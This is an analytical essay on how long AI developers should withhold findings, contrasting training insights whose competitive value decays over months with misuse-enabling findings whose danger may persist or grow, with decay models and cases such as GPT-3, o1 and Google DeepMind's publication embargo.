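# How Long to Withhold AI Findings: Temporary Leads and Lasting Misuse Risks

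## Two reasons to withhold a finding, and why time separates them

AI developers may withhold a finding because publishing it would help competitors catch up, or because it would help someone break into computers or make a weapon. The two decisions look the same from outside, but the reasons for them last for very different lengths of time. Competitors are working on the same problems and will probably find the result before long, after which withholding it no longer protects the company's lead. Someone trying to make a poison may search for years without success, and the equipment they need may get cheaper in the meantime, so publishing the finding could still be dangerous years later.

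A *training insight* is knowledge of how to build or train AI systems better or more cheaply. A *misuse-enabling finding* is a result that makes it easier to cause deliberate harm. An *embargo* is a delay in publishing either one, which the holder intends to release on some date or after some event.

### What developers can hold back, and what it costs

A developer can publish some parts of an AI result without the rest. The paper describes the idea and the experiments. The code runs the experiments, and the dataset is the material the model learned from. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has posted so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies. The training recipe is the settings, data mixture and order of steps that made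 the model good, and a company can leave it out of a paper that otherwise looks complete. Security researchers can also withhold an attack method, which is a procedure for getting past a system's protections.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) split the release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They also pointed out that complete openness was already unusual in 2019. Few laboratories always published systems that others could run, and many left out details needed for a straightforward replication.

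Much of the harm from withholding findings falls on other scientists. Openness lets researchers build on each other's work and turn theory into applications, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) stressed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, even while making the case for more caution. Users also lose a way to check companies' claims. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. The Chinese science reporter 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reported that more than half had never produced a paper or preprint with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and that OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40% of the citations. The count probably overstates the secrecy. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts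 open models, noted that many firms publish through blog posts and technical reports, which the study left out. Some start-ups may also have had nothing to report.

Withholding a finding also hurts defenders, who cannot fix a weakness they don't know about. Whittlestone and Ovadya added that restricted release can concentrate control over AI in a few rich research groups and countries. Openness also gives outsiders some view of laboratories' current projects, which they would need to hold those laboratories to account, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). All these harms last as long as the embargo does, so an embargo that made sense in its first month can later do more harm than good.

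### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for harm of this kind. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information because people already accept that it can be harmful.

Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of a fission bomb, or the news that somebody has built one, may be enough for a capable group to start work on its own. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. These distinctions matter for embargoes because a developer can keep the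 data secret while the idea gets out. Bostrom also warned that secrecy can increase the danger, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by effect, which helps distinguish the two reasons for withholding. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor learns something and grows stronger at our expense, even if it bears us no ill will. An enemy hazard is the risk that the information strengthens someone who may attack us. Training insights mostly pose competitiveness hazards, while findings that enable misuse mostly pose enemy hazards. Some people instead withhold training insights because of what Bostrom called a development hazard, the risk that progress in a field will have bad consequences whoever is ahead. A laboratory that fears AI is moving too fast may want to keep a cheaper training method from the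 whole field, perhaps including itself.

### Two imaginary findings at three dates

Suppose one laboratory has discovered how to halve the cost of training a large AI model, and another has found a way to use an AI model to help design a toxin. What does each laboratory gain if it still hasn't published its finding after one month, one year or five years?

In month 1 the recipe is about as valuable as it will ever be. Rivals still pay the old price, while the holder can train the same model for half the money or a bigger one for the same money. If speeding up rivals is a harm worth avoiding, withholding the recipe avoids all of it. The toxin method can't poison anyone by itself, because an attacker also needs chemicals, a laboratory and considerable skill. These further requirements are called the *complementary inputs* of an attack. Few people have them, and most of those who do don't want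 to poison anyone, so withholding the method in month 1 slightly reduces the chance of a terrible attack.

By month 12, some rivals have probably found the recipe or another trick that saves as much. Employees have changed jobs and taken what they know with them. Keeping the recipe secret now holds back only the slower competitors. Hardly anything has changed for the toxin method, because few people were looking for it and a responsible chemist who stumbled on it would also have kept quiet.

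By month 60, the recipe may apply to a kind of model that nobody trains any more, so publishing it would be useful mainly to historians. The toxin method could have become easier to use, because equipment is cheaper and an AI model may be able to talk an untrained person through bench work that used to take a chemist. With more people able to use the method, withholding it may prevent more harm in the fifth year than it did in the first.

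All this assumes that nobody else publishes. Once someone does, withholding either finding achieves almost nothing. Sceptics of restricted release argue, in Whittlestone and Ovadya's summary, that a sufficiently motivated group is likely to develop and release the same thing anyway. This objection is strong for the recipe, because many well-funded companies pay people to look for it. It is weaker for the toxin method, unless any good chemist with a good AI model would arrive at it in an afternoon. How hard a finding is to rediscover and how many people are trying often matter more than how dangerous it looks.

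### Four time profiles

The *time profile* of a finding is how the harm avoided by withholding it changes from month to month. The recipe has a **falling** profile. Bostrom described the same pattern in military research, where a leading country may accept that its discoveries will eventually leak and rely on a steady stream of new ones to stay ahead. He added that discoveries may leak faster as the gap widens, so a bigger lead does not necessarily last longer. This complication also applies to companies.

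The toxin method has a **flat** profile between month 1 and month 12. The profile stays flat as long as few people are searching, the complementary inputs do not become less scarce, and no defence appears. Those conditions can easily last a year, but they seem much less likely to last five years in a field that moves as fast as AI.

The toxin method after that has a **rising** profile, and biology has a real precedent for it. Bostrom observed that the genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the Spanish flu virus were in the public domain while machines for synthesising DNA were getting better and more available. Readers could do more with the same published sequences as the machines improved. Anyone who judged those publications only by what attackers could do at the time would have underestimated the risk.

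Finally, a profile can **end abruptly when a defence arrives**. Researchers commonly report a software flaw to its maker in private, for example, and describe it publicly once a fix exists. A much larger case came to light in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Once a system has moved to those standards, the secret methods are useless against it.

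"Abruptly" is a slight overstatement, because each system becomes safe on its own date. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, a target they moved up from several years out. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, any messages an eavesdropper recorded before the move stay exposed after it.

The profile is probably rising until the move is complete. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Computing power is thus the complementary input, and it tends to get cheaper. The embargo is also weak because two companies reached such findings separately, which suggests that a third could, and because the announcement itself revealed that there is something to find. In Bostrom's terms,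 the companies have kept the data but released the idea. They may have had little choice, since it is hard to persuade the owners of millions of systems to replace their cryptography without giving a reason.

### One finding, two profiles

The recipe that halves training costs helps rival companies, but it also puts a capable model within reach of groups that could not afford to train one before, and some of those groups may want a model without safeguards. These are two reasons to withhold the recipe, and they change differently over time. The competitive reason weakens as rivals catch up. The misuse reason can stay as strong or grow stronger, because rivals who rediscover the recipe may also keep it secret, and criminals would still lack it even if five companies had it. A laboratory that considered only competition would see no reason to wait beyond month 12, and might publish just as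 the misuse reason was growing stronger.

A dangerous finding can also contain a part with competitive value. Suppose the toxin method depends on a clever way of training models on chemical data. Rivals will find that training insight, so its competitive value will fade, but the danger of the method as a whole will not.

When a finding has both commercial value and potential for misuse, a company can also easily cite misuse while acting to protect its lead. Brundage and colleagues warned against using concerns about misuse as an excuse for secrecy motivated by corporate competitiveness. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, called this the pretext problem and proposed that researchers describe what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. Others can also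 ask when those reasons will cease to apply. A company worried about rivals should be able to say roughly when the worry will lapse, while one worried about misuse should be able to name the defence, or the change in circumstances, that would let it publish. An open-ended embargo on an ordinary efficiency trick deserves some suspicion if the stated reason is misuse.

### How the field came to debate delay

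Machine-learning researchers long took openness for granted. Brundage and colleagues wrote in February 2018 that when researchers did withhold results, it was usually over intellectual property, for instance to avoid being "scooped" on a later result. They also asked whether researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings for security reasons, drawing on precedent from computer security, but left the question open. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that same year that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing.

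The argument became public in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Some researchers praised the caution, and others accused the company of seeking publicity. Crootof responded with a list of factors to weigh before publication, two of which concerned time. One was when the harm is likely to occur, including whether there will be time to prepare responses. The other was whether the harm will be fleeting or lasting. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that a delay could make a substantial difference if people used it to build defences. None of the three tried to specify how long a delay should last.

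Commercial reasons then became more prominent. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An embargo that short fits a falling profile because it implies that a paper loses most of its competitive value within half a year. The head of the start-up Iris.ai objected that the restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Google's researchers had already published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid to use it, as the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarked in 许's report. By October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what independent safety evaluators could publish,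 for fear of exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

The cryptography findings renewed concern about misuse and led to a more drastic proposal than an embargo. VandeHei reported that the US government asked the laboratories to pause this research altogether, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), took the opposite side, arguing that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic relayed Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) took a middle position, arguing that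 the research should be done but that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Anthropic had shared a separate set of findings, on lattice cryptography, privately in November. Much of this disagreement is about whether adversaries would find the weaknesses on their own before defenders have finished replacing the old cryptography.

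## How fast a withheld training insight loses its value

How long a training insight is worth withholding depends largely on its *lead time*, the period when its holder has it and rivals do not. The lead ends at *parity*, when rivals have the same insight or capability. The evidence mostly suggests that leads on training insights last months, although some companies seem to keep an overall advantage for years.

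### How a lead ends

Companies that train language models run similar experiments on similar models, so they often find the same things. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws, according to Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Publication helped everyone who had not worked the laws out, but it probably taught those two companies little.

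Employees who change jobs also spread ideas. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called the movement of staff and interns an important route for ideas, at a time when most leading laboratories published freely. An engineer who takes no files still remembers which experiments worked and, perhaps more usefully, which ones failed after months of work.

Training insights also leak when people talk. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts in AI and security about how this kind of knowledge escapes. The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in a conversation or a conference talk. Important insights are not reliably harder to steal than trivial ones. The attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language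 models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Buck, who works outside the AI companies, occasionally hears what seem to be important trade secrets from people inside them, and gets good gossip about one company from friends at another.

A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called *distillation*. The rival's model gains some of the original's abilities, but the rival doesn't learn how the leader produced them. Buck and Anders think that developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so the capability gap makes their methods look more advanced than they are. Distillation can therefore let a rival match the abilities of the leader's model while the training insight stays secret, and that insight may still help the leader build its next model.

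Finally, knowing that something works can be enough for others to start trying to reproduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anyone who uses one can see roughly what it is doing and try to build another, whereas a subtle improvement to the training process may leave no visible trace.

### A simple model of decay

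The *rediscovery rate*, λ, is the chance per month that someone else independently finds a withheld result. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and never changes. The holder then has about a 90% chance of still being alone after one month, about 90% of that after two months, and so on. If rediscovery can happen at any moment, the chance of still being alone after *t* months is

e^(−λt)

With λ at 0.1, the chance that a laboratory is still alone with its insight is 55% after six months, 30% after a year and 9% after two years. After a six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's, a laboratory would therefore still be alone slightly more than half the time. The mean lead is the area under the curve, 1/λ, or ten months. A few long leads pull up that average, and half of all leads would end within about seven months.

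More rivals mean a higher λ. If five companies each have a 2% chance per month of finding the result, and they search independently, λ is about 0.1. With ten such companies, λ is about 0.2 and the mean lead falls to five months. Automated research also raises λ, since a company with thousands of AI agents can try more ideas in a month than one that relies on people. If automation doubled each of the ten rivals' chances, the mean lead would fall to two and a half months.

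That shorter lead might be worth just as much. If the holder also works twice as fast, it gets as much done in two and a half months as it previously did in five. Buck and Anders make the related point that two months of information from inside AI companies would contain far more if AI research sped up dramatically. If only the leader automates its research, its rivals rediscover its insights no faster than before.

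Leaks shorten the lead further. If there is also a 10% chance per month that the secret gets out, the two rates add up to 0.2 per month and the mean lead falls from ten months to five. Better security can reduce leaks but cannot stop other people from having the same idea, so in this example even perfect secrecy would give a mean lead of only ten months.

The formula describes how long the holder is the only one with the result, but withholding can remain useful after that. With ten companies that each have a 2% monthly chance, the first finds the result after five months on average, but at that point any particular company still has about a 90% chance of lacking it. If the first finder keeps quiet, the original holder's secrecy still slows down nearly all the others, whereas if it publishes, they all catch up at once. The competitive value of a secret therefore depends a good deal on how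 secretive the other companies are.

An insight can also become obsolete while it is still secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long an insight remains especially valuable, which depends on when someone else finds it and when something better replaces it. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that never discovered a method for halving the computing needed for training could expect to match the saving in about eight months through other improvements. The holder of the method would presumably have made some improvements too, and would stay ahead if the old method still worked alongside them.

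### What GPT-3 gave away

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave many details of the training, but OpenAI did not release the code or the weights. EleutherAI, a collective made up mostly of part-time contributors, began building a replica in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, apparently the first model of GPT-3's class whose weights outsiders could obtain.

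A researcher who examined nine such models in 2022 tried to estimate how much time each kind of information saved, or would have saved if OpenAI had published it.

| Information | Who would benefit | Best guess of time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
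| A large dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

Meta would have gained less from the code because it had more engineers, and more experienced ones. It finished the whole project in 78 days, including 33 days of training. The researcher was 90% confident that code published after a long delay would speed up the top developers' later models by no more than a month, since those companies already had their own code.

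The last row is surprising because OpenAI withheld what looked most useful for copying GPT-3, yet knowing that the model existed may have helped its strongest competitors more than the code would have helped anyone. GPT-3 showed that a much bigger model, trained on much more text, would be much better. The researcher estimates that it arrived 11 months earlier than expected, probably because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than anyone else. Google could then make a similar investment, knowing that the money would not be wasted.

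These figures are one person's judgements, and the ranges are very wide. The six-month estimate is particularly uncertain because the researcher could not separate the paper's effects from those of insider knowledge or the excitement after people began posting GPT-3's outputs online. The biggest obstacles for followers were getting the computing power and engineering skill needed to use a training insight, and withholding a paper would not have made either scarcer.

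### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model. The company trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Buck and Anders date the underlying work, known in rumours as "Q*", to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on the method.

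DeepSeek therefore took four months from the release of o1, but at least fourteen months from the time OpenAI had the method. This difference is a reason to be careful with claims about how far behind a rival is, because counting from the release understates the lead of the company that held the secret.

λ may have been low while OpenAI kept quiet and jumped once everyone could see that reasoning models worked. But DeepSeek could have been well on its way before the September 2024 release, in which case the release made less of a difference. OpenAI may not have known how long its lead was either. Buck heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the technique. A company that makes this mistake could publish something valuable while believing it was giving nothing away.

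DeepSeek also had a lot of computing hardware. The company became famous for reporting that the final training run of V3, an earlier model, used only $5.6 million worth of computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A group without that much hardware might not have built R1 by January even if it had known exactly how o1 worked.

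### How much the secrets are worth

If every useful idea spread within a few months, companies with the same amount of computing would build about equally good models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one the MIT researchers collected its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated or estimated the computing that went into training it. They then fitted this equation:

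ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(computing) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The period effect is progress that the whole field shared. The developer effect is how much better a company's models do than others with the same computing and release period, and the remainder is specific to one model. Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of computing. For the final period, the period effect was 0.692 and β was 0.789, so shared progress since the first period had the same effect as using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much computing.

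Developers also differed widely in how much they got out of their computing. DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Differences between companies explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the researchers included. Mertens and colleagues concluded that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

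This is the best evidence that company advantages persist, but it doesn't show that companies have been withholding methods that give a 60-fold advantage. The developer effect includes good datasets, skilled engineers and access to larger "teacher" models, as well as methods that a paper could reveal. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that outsiders might most suspect of having secrets, the margins of error are nearly as big as the effects. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. The most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their computing as the least efficient tenth, even after the researchers allowed for release date. Specialisation explains some of this gap, but the gap also suggests that companies cannot reliably repeat their own successes.

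Secret methods mattered least for the most capable models. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two. Methods made a bigger difference to small, cheap models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, with company-specific techniques contributing about as much as shared progress.

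The study left out reasoning models, so it doesn't cover secrets like the one behind o1. It also relied on a single website's guesses about how much computing went into some of the big proprietary models, although the main pattern held without those models. The more serious limitation for setting the length of embargoes is that the study estimates one average effect per company for the whole two and a half years, so a company that found a new trick every four months and lost each one four months later would look the same as a company with one great secret that nobody else ever found.

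Buck and Anders asked how much an outsider would learn by taking a job at a frontier AI company. Buck guessed that the private information would be about as useful as knowing today everything Buck would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer. Technical advances were historically the least important part of what insiders knew, partly because open-weight models are not very far behind and reveal a lot about how training works.

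Buck admits that the estimate is informal, and it measures something narrower than a commercial lead. Buck was interested in information that helps make AI safe, and many tricks that save a company millions of dollars are useless for that. Buck also already hears more than most outsiders do, so the figure might be higher for a competitor with no friends at OpenAI. Still, 2.5 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading companies are years ahead in their understanding of AI.

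### Short leads and lasting advantages

Much of the disagreement goes away if insights differ in how hard they are to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. Suppose that half of a company's insights are easy, with a λ of 0.5 and a mean lead of two months, and half are hard, with a λ of 0.02 and a mean lead of 50 months. Half the leads would end within about five months, but the average lead would be 26 months. Someone who studied typical secrets and someone who studied the company's overall advantage could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

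With a mixture, a secret that has lasted a year will probably last much longer than a new one, whereas with a single constant λ the expected remaining lead would be the same for both. Nearly all the easy secrets are gone after a year and about 79% of the hard ones remain, so a secret that has lasted that long is probably a hard one. A company can draw this conclusion about its own secret only if it is sure that no one else has found it, which the o1 story suggests is difficult to know.

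Companies can also replace their secrets as they lose them, like the leading country in Bostrom's example from military research. A team that found the last good insight is more likely than most to find the next one, and competitors who learn the insight don't acquire the team's skill. If most of the lasting advantage comes from this skill, a company gives up much less by publishing one old insight than its overall lead would suggest.

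Security can also keep an insight secret for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights can escape and described five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments and monitoring for disloyal employees. At the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states, researchers would work in isolated buildings, accept limits on travel, and never belong to more than one high-sensitivity compartment. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so a company that went this far would keep its existing secrets longer but might discover fewer new ones.

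### Using up a lead

A lead can be useful for safety as well as for profit. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness about algorithms and code would make the race to build very advanced AI closer, since developers would then differ mainly in their computing power and data. If the leading developer needed six months to make an otherwise finished system safe, it would lose first place to a less careful developer unless its lead was long enough to cover the delay. Bostrom had the same worry about safety measures that make a system slower or less capable, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use them without falling behind.

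The findings of Mertens and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat. If computing power already explains most of the performance of the best models, sharing algorithms would narrow the gap between competitors less than Bostrom feared. Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, such as outside help with safety, and thought the right policy might depend on timing. Insights published long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then even if they had been withheld. In the decay model with λ at 0.1, a company has less than a 3% chance of still being the only one with an insight after three years. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

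A company can also slow itself down directly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (announcement reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

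Delaying training by six weeks may substantially affect Anthropic's position in the race, but it makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's forecasters modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks and can use what they discover once training begins.

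The same forecasters expected a larger effect from a rule that makes companies wait before using each new model to help develop the next. They estimated that if Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Unlike a single late start, a waiting period applies again with every new model, and it limits the research itself.

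Delaying training shortens a company's lead because its rivals continue at full speed. Withholding an insight has the opposite effect, because it slows the rivals that have not found it without slowing the company. A company that withholds its insights can therefore delay training and still keep some of its lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead, and publishing its best training methods during those six weeks could use up much of the rest.

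## Publishing a training insight after rivals have caught up

Once a company's closest rivals have the same training insight, publishing it gives up little of the company's lead. If its two closest rivals have also worked out the recipe that halves the cost of training, they might learn a few details from a paper, such as which variations failed, but they already train at the lower cost.

People outside these companies stand to gain much more. They can rerun the experiments, look for mistakes and check whether the saving was as large as the company claimed. John Ioannidis, whose team counted papers by AI unicorns, asked how anyone could otherwise tell whether such companies' claims are true and reproducible, Xu reported. Other researchers said the shortage of publications makes it harder to assess AI's energy use and safety. A paper alone may not be enough. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks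 companies have to release enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it, and that it matters little whether the results appear in a journal or on a blog.

A lab's nearest rival can catch up while its tenth-nearest is still behind, so publishing a training insight at that point may have a downside, even though it seems only to benefit science.

### Ten followers

Suppose the leader finds the recipe in month 0 and two close rivals find it in month 6. Ten slower developers would find it on their own in month 18. Suppose also that anyone who reads the paper needs three months to make the recipe work. The time publication saves then depends on when the leader publishes.

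| Leader publishes in | Saved by each close rival | Saved by each follower | Total for ten followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 3 months | 15 months | 150 months |
| Month 6, at parity | 0 | 9 months | 90 months |
| Month 12 | 0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| Month 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the leader waits until parity, publishing doesn't help its close rivals, but it still gives the followers 60% of the help they would have got in month 0. The leader can publish in month 6 if it only wants to stay ahead of its two rivals, but it has a reason to wait until month 15 if it is worried about how many developers can build powerful models cheaply.

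The followers might save less than the table suggests. If six of them are slow because they lack computing power, a paper won't help those six much, and publishing at parity saves the other four a total of 36 months. The leader also no longer controls the secret alone. If each rival has a 5% chance per month of publishing or leaking the recipe, the leader's silence after month 6 delays each follower by an average of

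(1 − e^(−0.1 × 9)) / 0.1 ≈ 5.9 months

rather than nine.

Some people in the industry doubt that secrecy slows anyone down. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported that employees of top laboratories commonly say people change jobs so quickly that the research might as well be public. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, thought instead that the retreat from open research was one of the things limiting the pace of AI, and that a slower pace might be good.

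Both could be right about different companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who change jobs therefore take their ideas mostly to companies that can pay enormous salaries, and a developer that can't afford them has to wait for the paper. But some well-known researchers left DeepMind to found start-ups, which may begin with much of what the leading companies know.

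Speeding up the ten followers could be bad, because three companies can agree to slow down or adopt a costly safety measure more easily than thirteen can, and one careless developer among the ten might release a model without safeguards. But someone who fears that a few rich companies will control AI could count the 90 months as the main benefit of publishing.

### How a laboratory can tell

In the example, the leader knows that its rivals caught up in month 6. A real laboratory has to guess when that happens, because its rivals keep secrets too.

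The most obvious clue that a rival has caught up is its new model. If the model is suddenly much cheaper or better, the rival may have found the same recipe, but it may also have found a different one or distilled somebody else's model. A laboratory that overlooks these possibilities will infer parity too early. It can also infer parity too late if it waits for a rival to release a model. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will learn less and less about what those companies know from the models on sale.

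A laboratory can learn less from a rival's silence if the rival is secretive. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has the recipe, that a rival with the recipe would have released a strikingly cheap model by now with 80% probability, and that a rival without it would not have released one. If no such model has appeared, the chance that the rival has the recipe drops to 17%. If the rival is secretive and would have released one with only 20% probability, the chance drops only to 44%.

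Prices are a poor clue to whether rivals have caught up. A company that trains more cheaply can charge less, but its prices also depend on the cost of running the model and on how much money it is willing to lose to win customers.

Hiring may be more useful because a laboratory knows which of its own employees understood the recipe and can usually find out where they went. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of him, according to Nolan. Google could reasonably assume that it no longer had exclusive access to what they knew about training, but it could not tell whether they would be willing to use that knowledge or whether their new employers would have any use for it. A laboratory also cannot learn from hiring whether a rival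 had the idea independently.

A rival's paper on the insight proves that the rival has it, but few such papers appear. Xu reported that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the Ioannidis team's criteria. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, explained that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances. The absence of a paper is therefore almost no evidence that a rival lacks the insight.

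These mistakes hurt different people. If the leader in the example wrongly inferred parity in month 2 and published, each close rival would get the recipe a month early. If it noticed parity six months late, academics would lose six months in which they could have scrutinized the recipe, and followers would get it six months late. A company that cares mostly about its lead will therefore prefer publishing late to publishing early.

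### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

A company that sets a fixed delay doesn't have to detect when rivals have caught up. Google DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers works this way. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times revealed the embargo in April 2025 and spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who also described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the delay as lasting up to six months, so some papers may have come out sooner.

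The scientists said the rules were meant to protect the company's edge in AI. In the worked example, a six-month delay would be exactly long enough to avoid helping the two close rivals, and publication would still save each of the ten followers nine months.

DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions unflattering results about Google's models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. The company apparently blocked some papers about other developers' flaws because it did not want to seem hostile.

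The lead-time argument doesn't justify blocking these papers. Learning that Gemini had done badly on a test would not help OpenAI train better models, and the paper would be no more publishable once OpenAI had caught up. A paper about a flaw in OpenAI's model could help OpenAI fix it, which would hurt Google's competitive position but benefit anyone who uses the model. Some papers about flaws could also help attackers, but the reported motive for blocking was diplomatic.

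One staff scientist called being unable to publish a "career killer", and the restrictions were a direct reason for some people to leave. Another staff member complained that the company had come to care more about products than about research for the public good. Márquez reported in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a current researcher could not imagine Google publishing the Transformer paper today. Google's managers might regard this objection as the best argument for the embargo, because that 2017 paper is the basis of today's language models.

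According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged the policy change.

Google does not appear to have announced any loosening since then. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some research as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. He gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind that August. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they can say. These limits are separate from the embargo on papers, but they do not suggest that the company is becoming more open.

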